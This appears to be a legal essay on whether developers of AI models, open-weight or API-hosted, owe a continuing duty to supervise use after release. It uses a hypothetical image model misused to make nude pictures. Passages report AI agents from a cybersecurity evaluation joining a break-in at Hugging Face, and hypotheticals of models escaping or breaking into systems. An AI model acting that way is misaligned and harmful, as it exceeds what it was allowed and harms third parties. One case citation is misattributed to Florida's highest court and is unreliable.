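For a model behind an API, his account clearly includes duties after release. Besides reading requests and closing accounts, the developer can verify who its users are and catch attempts to train away the model's safeguards. If its employees fail to monitor use adequately and someone causes harm as a result, the developer may have been negligent even if nothing is wrong with the model. How much monitoring is enough depends on the whole system. For example, if software flags suspicious accounts for human review, a developer with unreliable software may need more reviewers.

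If the app builder had used Heron through the API, the woman would have a simple argument. Her letter told the developer which service was making the pictures. The developer could have found and closed the account, perhaps in an afternoon, but did nothing for a year.

A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control, as Ramakrishnan notes, so it has to take nearly all its precautions before release. Stripping out Heron's safeguards takes only modest skill, so the developer should find out what Heron can do without them and use that to decide whether to publish the weights, keep them behind an API, or give them only to trusted users. The woman would argue that the developer knew how easily Heron could be turned into a tool for abuse and published it anyway.

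On this view, a developer that can't supervise a model after release should be more careful about publishing it, and can't defend itself merely by saying it no longer controlled the weights. Publication isn't negligent in itself, though, because a court applying a standard of reasonable care must also consider the benefits. Ramakrishnan lists several, including independent safety research and less concentration of power in a few companies. If the case involves a general image model with many lawful uses, the woman might well lose this argument.

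The kind of injury she suffered also makes a negligence claim harder. The law requires people to take care not to cause physical injury, but it covers emotional and purely financial harm only in narrow circumstances. She would have a better case if a stranger had seen the pictures, tracked her down and attacked her. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty to cover models that behave much like a human wrongdoer, such as a sales agent that defrauds a customer. When a model has clearly malfunctioned, he would also let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. Neither change obviously helps the woman, because Heron was doing what the app builder had trained it to do.

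### The duty to warn after sale

Not everyone would rely on negligence. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue for different rules for different kinds of AI harm, with products liability, the law on defective goods, as one candidate. Under Section 10 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a commercial seller or distributor is liable if, after a sale, it fails to give a warning that a reasonable seller would have given. States differ on whether they accept this duty.

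The woman would first have to show that Heron is a product and that the developer distributed it commercially. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot did, which helps her claim over the API copy. Ramakrishnan thinks products liability arguably applies to free weights if a company gives them away for commercial advantage, such as attracting paying customers, and almost certainly doesn't if it had no such motive.

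Section 10 then sets four conditions, and a claim needs all of them.

The seller must know, or have reason to know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm. The woman's letter would probably satisfy this for either copy. Without a letter, the API developer is more exposed to liability, since the evidence is on its own servers. But the Institute's commentary says that constantly monitoring products in use is usually too great a burden to require. A seller may have to investigate when it has good reason to suspect a serious new risk. Only the makers of prescription drugs and medical devices have traditionally had to keep testing and watching for unknown dangers. So for most products, the seller has to respond to information but not go looking for it. A court would have to treat developers like drug companies to make them supervise their models under section 10.

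The developer must also be able to identify the people who need the warning, and it must be reasonable to assume that they don't know about the risk. The API developer can identify its account holders, while a developer that publishes weights knows at most who filled in a download form. In the woman's case the second requirement fails for both copies, because the app builder already knew about the risk. The card company is a better candidate for a warning, because it would want to know if a new trick made its greeting-card app produce nude pictures.

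The warning must then be able to reach these people, and they must be able to act on it. The API developer can email the card company or block the trick directly. If the developer released the weights, somebody at the card company has to see a public notice and install a filter, and users of a renamed derivative probably won't see the notice.

Finally, the risk must be great enough to justify the burden of warning people. Posting a notice costs almost nothing, even after people have downloaded copies of the model. Few risks would justify the expense of tracing every derivative.

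Section 10 therefore suits a newly discovered flaw that honest users would want to fix, but it does little about people who misuse a model on purpose. It also requires only warnings. Under section 11, a seller must recall a product only if the government orders it to under a specific law, though a seller that chooses to start a recall is liable for handling it carelessly. Some developers withdraw things voluntarily. Choi recounts that researchers at MIT created TinyImages, a database that became widely used for training image-recognition systems, and took all of it down when they discovered troubling flaws in it.

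### The duty that comes from starting to supervise

A company with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers someone who undertakes to provide a service to another and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect a third person. They may be liable for physical harm that their carelessness causes the third person if it increased the risk of that harm, if they had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person, or if the harm resulted from someone relying on them.

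Suppose Heron's developer tells the card company that it screens every API request for threats and sexual abuse, so the card company doesn't build its own screen. The developer then stops reviewing the alerts without telling the card company, and a stalker uses the app to plan an attack on a woman he has been threatening. The victim has a claim under the third situation because the card company relied on the developer. If the card company owed her a duty to prevent such misuse, the developer had arguably taken over that duty as well. The first situation is harder to prove, because courts usually ask whether the defendant left things worse than if it had never offered to help.

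The downloaded copy can give rise to the same duty, though less often. The developer might promise Hugging Face that it will review every derivative that uses the Heron name, and Hugging Face might then drop its own checks. Or the developer might tell a victim that it is dealing with the matter, and she might then not go to the police. But the developer probably undertakes nothing by banning harassment in its license, because it has reserved a right to act and hasn't offered anyone a service. A form for reporting abuse is a closer case, and depends largely on what the developer promises in it.

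The duty also extends only as far as the undertaking, so a developer that offers to look for sexual images of children does not take on a duty to look for fraud. Because section 324A requires physical harm, the woman in the nude pictures would again not be covered unless she had also been physically harmed.

Awkwardly, this rule gives developers that publish weights a reason not to review how their models are used. A developer that makes no promises and does no review has no duty under section 324A, while one that starts a review program and runs it badly may be liable. An API developer has less reason to avoid monitoring, because on Ramakrishnan's account failing to monitor can be negligent even if the developer never promised to do it.

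### What a developer would lose with each defense

Lawmakers could penalize poor supervision by taking away a legal defense instead of creating a new duty. The effect would depend on which defense they took away.

The developer would probably begin by arguing that it owed the woman no duty. Courts sometimes accept this argument for whole categories of ordinary business. Car dealers, for example, needn't check that their customers have driver's licenses, even though some customers will drive badly. A judge who took the same view of publishing models would dismiss the case before a jury heard it. If developers lost this argument, more cases would reach juries, including weak ones that are expensive to defend. Losing would matter most for downloaded copies, since an API developer that deals with its customers every day already looks less like a car dealer.

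The developer would also blame the app builder, because a deliberate crime by somebody else can break the legal link between a careless act and the resulting harm. But under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the crime doesn't break the link if its likelihood is what made the act careless. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), for example, Florida's highest court held that an organization that keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Section 449 already weakens the defense for the API copy, where preventing misuse is the main point of monitoring, so abolishing the defense would change little there, though it would change more for the downloaded copy.

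A developer that loses the defense could also have to pay all of the victim's damages. App builders who make nude pictures of strangers are often hard to find and may have no money. Where state law lets a victim collect the full amount from any one wrongdoer, the developer would have to pay the app builder's share and then try to recover it from the builder.

Software licenses usually disclaim responsibility for nearly everything, and courts have mostly enforced these disclaimers since the mid-1990s, especially when the only loss is money, as Choi explains. They can stop the card company from suing over a ruined product launch, but they don't bind the woman. Striking them down would therefore help the developer's business customers but do almost nothing for strangers harmed by misuse.

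The narrowest option, and the only one to survive from the trademark argument, is to stop the developer from citing an unenforced ban in its own defense. The developer could still argue that it owed no duty, that the app builder was to blame, or that it had taken other precautions. The restriction might make little difference, since an unenforced ban is already poor evidence of care.

### Whether supervision would have prevented the harm

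Even a very careless developer isn't liable for harm that would have happened anyway. The woman must usually show that proper supervision would more likely than not have prevented her injury.

With the API copy, nothing the developer did after receiving her letter could have prevented the pictures that already existed, but closing the account would have stopped the later ones, at least for a while. The app builder might then have opened another account under a false name or switched to downloaded weights. Suppose the evidence shows a 40 percent chance that closing the account would have stopped him for good. Under the ordinary rule, she would lose her claim for the later pictures unless she could show that even a delay would have spared her some of them.

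Ramakrishnan points out, however, that judges are often more lenient about causation when there is strong proof of carelessness. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, and the crew noticed he was missing more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain didn't try to rescue him. Nobody could say whether a search would have saved him, but a federal appeals court made the defendant pay full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is wrong because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a court can find causation on that basis alone.

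Both rulings would help the woman with the API copy. The developer was wrong to ignore her letter because doing so made further pictures more likely. Like the captain, it failed to take an obvious available step.

Her case is weaker if the app builder already had the weights on his own machine when her letter arrived, because the developer couldn't have taken them back. It could have sued him, but he might have ignored the court or moved abroad. Judges can be lenient when they are unsure whether a precaution would have worked, but here there may have been none that could. Her case would be stronger if someone else had made the nude-picture version and posted it on Hugging Face, and the app builder had downloaded it months after her letter. A quick request to remove it might then have kept it from him.

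The developer would reply that the user could have used another company's model. This may well be true for ordinary images, but the reply would be less convincing if the developer's model, Heron, were much better than its rivals at producing a likeness of a particular person.

So supervision is most likely to prevent harm where a developer runs the model itself. For published weights, the stronger causal argument is usually about the decision to release them. If the developer had kept Heron behind its API, the app builder could not have retrained a private copy, although he might have found another model. But that argument is about whether to publish, and gives the developer no reason to supervise the model afterwards.

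### Bills that would widen liability

A bill that makes developers "liable for AI" may be referring to harm a model does that nobody asked for, or to harm a person deliberately uses it to do. In Ramakrishnan's example of the first, a model that a company was using internally escaped and broke into another company's systems. The app builder's pictures are an example of the second.

The SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal, deals with the first kind. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would leave stronger state laws in place. As of December 4, 2026, it was only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The liability provision would suit a case where a user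 asks an AI agent to book a flight and the agent breaks into an airline's computers. It would probably not help the woman, because the app builder got exactly the pictures he intended. A California statute already in force makes a similar distinction. It stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but it doesn't make them answer for every user.

Two other federal proposals are broader in some ways, but neither fits her case well. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in 2025 as S. 2937, would let injured people sue AI developers under a new federal products liability claim. Such a claim would probably work better for defective models than for sound models that someone has misused. The proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, for which the Federal Trade Commission would write the detailed rules, would require developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users",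 but the woman wasn't a user.

California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont have sought to codify or expand frontier developers' liability when others misuse or modify their models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. The piece opposes such measures, arguing that they would discourage companies from publishing their best models.

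California's bill SB 1047 would have applied only to very large AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of catastrophe, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. This duty would have extended to copies that other people had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The state legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

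Other state bills cover particular products. Michigan's SB 760 would let minors sue over harm from companion chatbots and seek punitive damages, and Florida's SB 482 proposed claims of up to $10,000 per violation against the chatbots' operators. Neither would cover an image model like Heron, and the harm to the woman would have been far too small for SB 1047 to apply.

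## The view that responsibility passes to the user at release

Some people who publish or invest in open software strongly oppose bills that make developers pay for other people's misuse. They think that whoever decides what to do with a model should answer for the result. Even in its strongest form, this view ends only the developer's responsibility for how the model is used. If Heron's developer trained it on stolen photographs or ignored alarming test results before release, people could still sue over that.

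The view best fits models whose weights users can download. A developer that runs Heron on its own servers takes part in every use, so it can't easily claim that its responsibility ended at release.

### The freedom to run a program for any purpose

The idea is older than modern AI. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Richard Stallman uses "freedom 0" to mean the freedom to run a program however and for whatever purpose you wish. He opposes license terms that ban particular uses, partly because people disagree about ethics. For example, the animal-rights group PETA once proposed a license that would forbid using software to cause pain to vertebrates, while Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. If every programmer added a ban, anyone using an operating system would have to check hundreds of licenses before starting a task, and he expects that most people would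 give up and use proprietary software. AI models could have the same problem, since someone who merges Heron with two other models would have to obey the restrictions on all three.

Stallman also thinks such bans achieve little. Fraud is already a crime, so a license term against it adds nothing. A term against torture would fail because a government that tortures also runs the courts that would have to enforce it. He doubts that copyright can support any limits on use, a question that Henderson and Lemley have since examined for AI models.

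Stallman's essay is about licenses rather than liability, so someone could agree that Heron's license should forbid nothing and still think the developer should have acted on the woman's letter. But Stallman thinks no developer should have power over what users do, and a duty to supervise would require every developer to keep that power. If he is right, the law can't sensibly punish developers for not using it.

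The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, has written a license along these lines for AI models, called OpenMDW. White (2025), in *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*, explains that older licenses were designed for code, while a model release also includes weights, data and documentation. OpenMDW covers all of these and doesn't limit their use. It also doesn't restrict what people do with a model's outputs, as some other licenses do. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source licenses, and reported that NVIDIA had adopted it for 19 models. NVIDIA sells the chips that many people use to run models, so it gains when models spread. In *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), the license's own project counted 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers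 by the end of August.

OpenMDW goes further than the strongest form of the view by making the user solely responsible for clearing other people's rights in the materials, including any copyrights, even though the developer chose the training data. John Colagioia (2026) objected to this in *For Approval*, on the Initiative's mailing list. As he reads the terms, providers admit that they may not own what they are licensing, and a user can't sue them even if the providers took the material from that user. He also doubts that a model can be copyrighted.

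### What the developer doesn't know about a use

Whether a use is harmful often depends on facts that the developer doesn't have. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, describe how one organization may train a model, another own the machines that run it, a third turn it into a service and a fourth sell a product built on that service. They argue that in most cases the company that brings the product to users is the one responsible for any harm. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in companies that a duty to supervise could affect.

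Ben Brooks, who wrote the AI Frontiers article against precautionary limits on open models, adds that a company using a model in health care or legal services knows better than a distant laboratory what the job requires. He has a stake in the question. He used to lead public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, according to his AI Frontiers profile, *Ben Brooks*. Ramaswamy and Perault report that he now does the same job at Black Forest Labs.

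The best evidence for this argument comes from a July 2026 attack in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that they were OpenAI agents from a cybersecurity evaluation and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading models behind commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days.

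This is a single case, and it comes from Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models. The company adds that the case isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The safeguards that failed were automatic, and a provider can sometimes do better by checking who its customers are. Anthropic does this in Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organizations early use of its cybersecurity models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

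Context also matters less for some uses than for others. A nude picture of an adult may be harmless if she agreed to it, and Heron's developer can't tell whether she did. But no context would excuse a sexual picture of a child. And developers sometimes learn the context later, as Heron's developer did from the woman's letter.

A defender of the view would point out that complaints can be mistaken or malicious. If a mayor complained about an app that draws unflattering cartoons of him, a developer that feared liability would probably side with him, whereas a court would hear both sides. This is a good reason not to make developers decide hard cases, but the woman's case wasn't a hard one.

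### The user who chooses the harm

Stallman compares software to a pen. Somebody may use a pen to write an order to torture a dissident, but we wouldn't want its maker to control what people write. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it. While the state was considering the bill, Brooks said this was like asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write or print.

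Copyright law now treats some suppliers similarly. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for Cox, an internet provider that music companies had sued over its customers' illegal copying. A provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) explains that a provider isn't liable merely for continuing its service when it knows about the infringement. Seven justices joined the Court's opinion. The ruling covers copyright, not negligence. If the same test applied to AI misuse, the woman's letter would not make Heron's developer liable, but someone who published a version made for undressing strangers might be.

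The White House has proposed broader protection for developers. In March 2026 it recommended that Congress stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful conduct with their models, while leaving general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety in place, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, compares the proposal to the statutory defenses that protect gun manufacturers.

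Such a shield would need a line between what the developer did and what the user did. Tran (2026) argues in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that this line is blurred for generative AI, because the model's design and the user's input together produce the output. The pen and paper comparisons hide this, because paper adds nothing to what the customer writes, while Heron supplies the skill that the app builder lacks. Tran expects that a narrow state law, such as one requiring a chatbot to have a crisis protocol, would survive under the federal proposal. A law requiring ongoing monitoring would be easier to attack, because a developer could say that the state was really punishing it for what users did.

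A practical objection is that the app builder may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, which would leave the victim with nothing. The usual answer is that this is true of many crimes. Someone stabbed by a penniless stranger can't make the company that made the knife pay for the injury. The stranger's poverty is a reason to help the victim, but it doesn't show that the knife maker should pay.

That answer is weaker if the developer could foresee the harm. Defenders of the strong form can accept that the woman should be able to sue over the decision to publish, which came before release. They can also accept Choi's point that giving something away doesn't excuse carelessness. But Ramaswamy and Perault write that open-source developers "should not be held liable for downstream misuse", and a court could read that as barring her claim over the release too. Their position protects developers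 more than the argument about the user's choice can justify.

### Small developers and large ones

Paulus Schoutsen wrote Home Assistant as a small program to automate the lights in his home. He published it, other people improved it, and by 2024 millions had installed it. Ramaswamy and Perault use it as an example of what open publication makes possible. It also illustrates the problem with a duty to supervise, because one programmer could not have watched millions of users. If the law had required him to, he might have kept the program to himself.

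Large companies can more easily afford lawyers and reviewers, so a continuing duty to supervise might drive out smaller developers. Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies have to rent their AI from a handful of companies. Developers who sell access to closed models would also find most rules easier to follow, since they still control their models.

The evidence for this argument is mostly about the value of open models. Ramaswamy and Perault cite economic research estimating that switching from closed models to open ones in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent and saved consumers $25 billion. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by a US government agency, also found that open weights spread control of the market beyond a few large developers. But neither source estimates what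 supervision would cost or how many developers would stop publishing because of it. A light duty, such as answering complaints, might cause very few to stop.

Some open developers are also among the richest companies in the world and could certainly pay people to answer correspondence. More than 270 organizations have signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter that opposes premature restrictions on open models. They include Google, Amazon, Meta, NVIDIA, Andreessen Horowitz and Black Forest Labs, along with many start-ups. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed even though they offer mostly closed models.

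Commercial interests affect both sides. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers on which customers run open models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, didn't sign the letter, and The Next Web quotes the investor Bill Gurley as saying that open weights compete with Anthropic's business strategy. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

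The law could exempt small developers. Brooks objects that a developer that crosses the threshold would suddenly face uncertain liability with no clear way to comply. But he also says that the most advanced models take immense capital and that only a few well-funded companies may be able to build them. If so, a high threshold would affect few developers like Schoutsen. A better objection to the exemption is that even a rich company can't control published weights, as the letter's signatories concede. Google could do more than Schoutsen, but much less than it can with a model on its own servers.

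Ramaswamy and Perault also worry about China, reporting that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. If an American duty to supervise made American companies stop publishing their models, even more people would turn to Chinese models, and the duty would be hard to enforce against the companies that make them.

### Privacy and independence

Many people run a model on their own machines so that nobody else can see what they do with it. NTIA gives health care and finance as fields where this matters. Brooks contrasts "parchment guarantees" with technical ones. A hospital that sends patient records to a hosted model has to trust the provider's promise not to misuse them. If the hospital runs the weights itself, the provider never receives the records. Similarly, when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after the break-in, neither the attackers' data nor the stolen passwords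 and keys had to leave its own systems.

Running a model yourself also means that nobody else can switch it off. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Next Web, it wasn't practical to apply a nationality rule to a shared cloud service, so Anthropic turned both models off worldwide, three days after launching Fable 5. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, released that model the next day and cited the ban as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 percent. Zhipu had a commercial interest in saying this, but a business that had built its product on Fable 5 would probably have agreed.

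If supervision meant watching every use, it would destroy these benefits. Heron would have to send information about its use from the hospital's computers to its developer, and people who wanted privacy would remove the reporting code or choose another model. But a developer can also search public sites for harmful derivatives and read complaints without learning anything about the hospital. The app builder, for example, sold his service openly, so the woman could find it without looking inside his computer. The privacy argument is therefore strong against a duty to monitor private use but weak against a duty to respond to what is already public.

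A duty to withdraw models raises a different problem. Ramaswamy and Perault call a law that requires developers to revoke licenses a ban in disguise, because they say open-source licenses, by definition, can't be revoked. Their claim about licenses is slightly too strong. OpenMDW, for example, ends the rights of anyone who sues, claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, but it doesn't let the developer end a license because it dislikes how someone uses the model.

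### Punishing harmful uses by statute

Supporters of this view want harmful uses punished, but they want legislatures to forbid those uses instead of leaving it to each developer's license. Stallman makes this point about fraud, and Ramaswamy and Perault want lawmakers to make sure the authorities can pursue people who misuse open tools.

For the woman, a statute against making sexual pictures of people without their consent has clear advantages over a license. It applies to the app builder whichever copy of Heron he used, including one from an unofficial site. Prosecutors don't have to wait for the developer to take an interest, and they can demand records from the app builder's bank to identify him. Elected lawmakers decide what the statute forbids, rather than a company's lawyers. She could sue for damages, however, only if the statute gave her that right.

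Brooks has a partial answer for wrongdoers whom the courts can't reach because they are anonymous or abroad. He describes risk management as a shared task, in which banks can block payments, social networks can remove material and laboratories that make DNA to order can control what they supply. A payment company might close down the nude-picture app without learning who ran it.

Punishment is much less useful for a catastrophe. In a statement on the open letter in July 2026, Anthropic worried that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building defenses would take years. Imprisoning the attacker afterwards would do little to make up for the harm, and a duty to supervise published weights would hardly help either, because the attacker could prepare in private. The most important safeguards in such a case come before release.

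### What the view concedes

Several defenders of open models would accept rules on release. Brooks writes that, if necessary, the law could require developers of the most advanced models to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with government institutes and record why they decided to publish. He would also allow limits on technology with no plausible lawful use. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt. It says this is close to a consensus.

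There is less agreement on what to do when a test raises concerns. Brooks would restrict a model only on confident evidence of a risk that nobody could reduce by cheaper means. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, calls each new open-weight model "another uncontrolled experiment on the public" unless safeguards improve substantially. Brooks based his case partly on the claim, in August 2025, that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The Hugging Face break-in, less than a year later, makes that much harder to believe, at least for hacking.

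Supporters of this view can more easily accept a duty to document a model honestly, because users who are to take responsibility for it need to know what it can do and how it fails. Ramaswamy and Perault accept that where the law requires disclosure, the duty should usually fall on whoever originally trained the model, because later developers may not have the information.

By the view's own reasoning, a developer is liable for defects it knew about, although OpenMDW disclaims responsibility for defects as far as the law allows. Suppose Heron's developer knew that the model sometimes produced sexual images when a user asked for a picture of children at a party, and published it without a warning. The argument that the user is to blame doesn't apply here, because the card company couldn't have known about the defect and its customer chose nothing harmful.

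It is harder to say what the developer owes if it discovers the defect a month after release. NTIA warned in 2024 that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after developers had released the models that posed it, so even a developer that tested carefully will sometimes be in this position. The defect was in Heron from the start, and the developer could post a public notice about it without watching anyone. If supporters of the view accept a duty to post one, much like the duty to warn after sale, they accept that some responsibility continues after release.

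## The view that responsibility follows control, and what franchise law shows

A developer that finds a defect in published weights can't repair other people's copies, but it can still tell people about the defect. On the control view, each party is responsible for whatever it can still change, so the developer's responsibility continues.

In *Responsibility follows control* (July 2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the free website-building software Drupal, argues for dividing responsibility for an open-weight model among four parties. The developer is responsible for how it tested the model and for the decision to release it. The site that hosts the weights is responsible for giving accurate information about where a file came from and whether it is intact. The company that builds a product is responsible for what the model can access and do in that product, and users are responsible for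 deliberate misuse. Several parties may share responsibility for one incident if each had its own chance to prevent it.

Buytaert thinks the debate over open weights focuses too much on the decision to release, so he devotes much of his essay to product builders. If an AI agent proposes deleting an article from a newspaper's website, whoever set up the site's software has already decided whether the agent has permission to delete anything, whether an editor must approve first, and whether anyone can restore the article. Those people had the last chance to prevent a mistake, and the model's developer had no say in their decisions.

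His own project, Drupal, illustrates the developer's side. People can use it to run fraudulent websites, and he doesn't hold the project responsible for that. But when someone privately reports a security flaw, Drupal's security team keeps it quiet while preparing a fix, then publishes a warning and tells site owners to upgrade. The team can't make anyone install the fix, but it controls when and how it warns people. A duty like this would continue after release without requiring anyone to watch what users do.

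In the woman's case, the principle clearly makes the app builder responsible, since he retrained Heron, built the service and chose what it was for. The developer's responsibility is less clear, because its license gives it the legal power to order him to stop, but it may have no practical way to enforce the order. In franchise cases, courts have had to decide whether powers like this count as control.

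### How courts treat a franchisor's control

A franchise is an independent business that pays to operate under another company's name and according to its plan. Most Domino's shops belong to local owners. The company that owns the name, called the franchisor, has to control quality or it could lose its trademark. But that control can expose it to vicarious liability, which means having to pay for another person's wrong without being at fault. A delivery company usually pays when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist, because it directs the driver's work. People injured at a franchise have argued that a franchisor with a detailed rulebook directs its franchisees in the same way.

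In June 1999 Harvey Pierce, a jail inmate on work release, walked off his job at an Arby's restaurant in Madison, Wisconsin. He crossed the street to a Wal-Mart parking lot and shot his former girlfriend Robin Kerl, her fiancé David Jones, and then himself. Jones and Pierce died, and Kerl was permanently disabled. Kerl and Jones's estate sued Dennis Rasmussen, Inc., the local company that ran the restaurant, for carelessly supervising Pierce. They argued that Arby's was vicariously liable for that carelessness.

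The local company had paid $32,500 for its license and owed 3.5 percent of its sales each month. The contract gave Arby's a great deal of control. The company had to follow the Arby's manual strictly, buy from approved suppliers, and carry at least $1 million of liability insurance that also covered Arby's. Arby's could inspect the restaurant, test the food, and end the license if the company didn't correct a violation within ten days. But on staffing, the contract mostly just required the company to hire, train and properly supervise enough qualified and courteous people.

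The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled for Arby's in *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc.* (2004). Justice Diane Sykes reasoned that franchisors commonly set standards like these to protect their names, so they would almost always be liable if standards amounted to control. She also reasoned that vicarious liability is meant to give employers a reason to make their workers careful. This works because employers manage their workers from day to day, whereas a distant franchisor has much less opportunity to prevent an accident.

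Sykes therefore held that a franchisor is vicariously liable only if it controls, or has a right to control, the daily operation of "the specific aspect of the franchisee's business" that allegedly caused the harm. Here, that aspect was the supervision of staff. Arby's could have ended the license but couldn't have stepped in to manage Pierce, and Sykes did not accept that the power to end a license amounts to a right to control daily operations.

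The ruling covered only vicarious liability. A franchisor can still be liable for its own carelessness, but courts also consider control when deciding whether it owed the victim a duty.

Ten years later, in *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza*, the Supreme Court of California considered a franchisor that had been closer to the events. Taylor Patterson took a job in November 2008 at a Domino's shop owned by Daniel Poff. She alleged that an assistant manager, Renee Miranda, groped her and made lewd comments whenever they shared a shift. She told Poff, and her father called the police and Domino's. Claudia Lee, who monitored shops in the area for Domino's, told Poff, "You've got to get rid of this guy." Poff suspended Miranda and began an investigation, and Miranda stopped coming to work.

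Four of the seven justices ruled for Domino's without a trial. Domino's inspected Poff's food, his deliveries and his employees' uniforms, but Poff hired and disciplined his own staff and had his own policy on sexual harassment. Justice Marvin Baxter held that a franchisor is liable in such a case only if it has kept or taken on a general right to control matters such as hiring, discipline and day-to-day behavior at work. In his view, Lee's remark was advice that Poff was free to ignore.

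Justice Kathryn Werdegar dissented because she thought a jury should decide whether that was true. Poff had testified that he fired another employee, Dave Knight, after Lee strongly hinted that there would be problems if Knight stayed. He also said that franchisees who didn't follow her suggestions were soon out of business. Werdegar reasoned that if Domino's could in practice force Poff to fire people, it shared control of them, whatever the contract said. She worried that the majority's approach would let franchisors opt out of an employer's legal duties.

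Werdegar mostly accepted the majority's statement of the law but disagreed about how it applied to Domino's. Even the majority agreed that the contract's description of the relationship wasn't decisive. An AI developer therefore couldn't count on avoiding responsibility just by stating in its terms that customers control everything.

### Rulings against franchisors

Other courts have let similar claims go ahead. In *Miller v. McDonald's Corp.* (1997), which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin discusses, a woman bit into a sapphire in a Big Mac. An Oregon appeals court held that a jury could find that McDonald's had a right to control the part of the business that went wrong, because the company had prescribed precise methods for handling food. Sykes thought this ruling gave too much weight to ordinary standards, but she noted that the Oregon judges had also looked at the particular practice that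 caused the harm.

A franchisor can also be held liable because it controls nearly everything about the franchisee's business. In *Nichols v. Arthur Murray, Inc.* (1967), a customer paid a California dance studio in advance for lessons and never received them. The franchisor had a right to control the employment of everyone at the studio. It also set minimum prices, chose who would finance the students' fees, and could refund students at the studio's expense. The court held the franchisor liable on the studio's contract with the customer.

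Judges have reached opposite results about the same company. In 1993 a Florida appeals court ruled against Domino's and called its reference guide "a veritable bible for overseeing a Domino's operation". The Supreme Court of California points out that courts in Oregon and Maine ruled for Domino's in 2009 and 2010 on closely related documents.

Robert Emerson, a professor of business law at the University of Florida, describes newer cases in *Franchisors in a Jam* (2022). In 2014, a federal court in Hawaii refused to dismiss a claim against Burger King by a customer injured by a Triple Whopper. In September 2020, a federal court in New Hampshire let a victim of sex trafficking sue the companies behind the brands of the hotels where the trafficking had happened. The next month, a federal court in Maryland dismissed a claim against a hotel franchisor over an assault because it found no evidence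 that the hotel was acting as the franchisor's agent.

Several of these rulings only allowed a case to continue, so they don't show that the franchisor would have had to pay. Sykes and Baxter both describe their own approach as the more common one. But the results are hard to predict when a franchisor's rules deal closely with what went wrong.

### Liability based on the name

Emerson would give more weight to the brand. About 58 percent of the people in his survey believed that the franchisor made and distributed all Baskin-Robbins ice cream, and 78 percent of the 250 franchisors' websites he reviewed did not distinguish who owned the various outlets. Customers rely on the brand, and the franchisor profits from their reliance. The franchisor is also better able than customers to spot a bad franchisee, because it sets the standards, can inspect the business, and can follow complaints online.

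Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, proposes the strictest version of this idea. He would make the owner of a trademark liable, together with the licensee, for what the licensee owes its customers. His rule would probably have changed the result of *Mobil Oil Corporation v. Bransford* (1995). An employee at a Mobil gas station, wearing a Mobil hat, had severely beaten a student. The Florida Supreme Court held that the use of Mobil's trademarks at the station didn't make Mobil liable.

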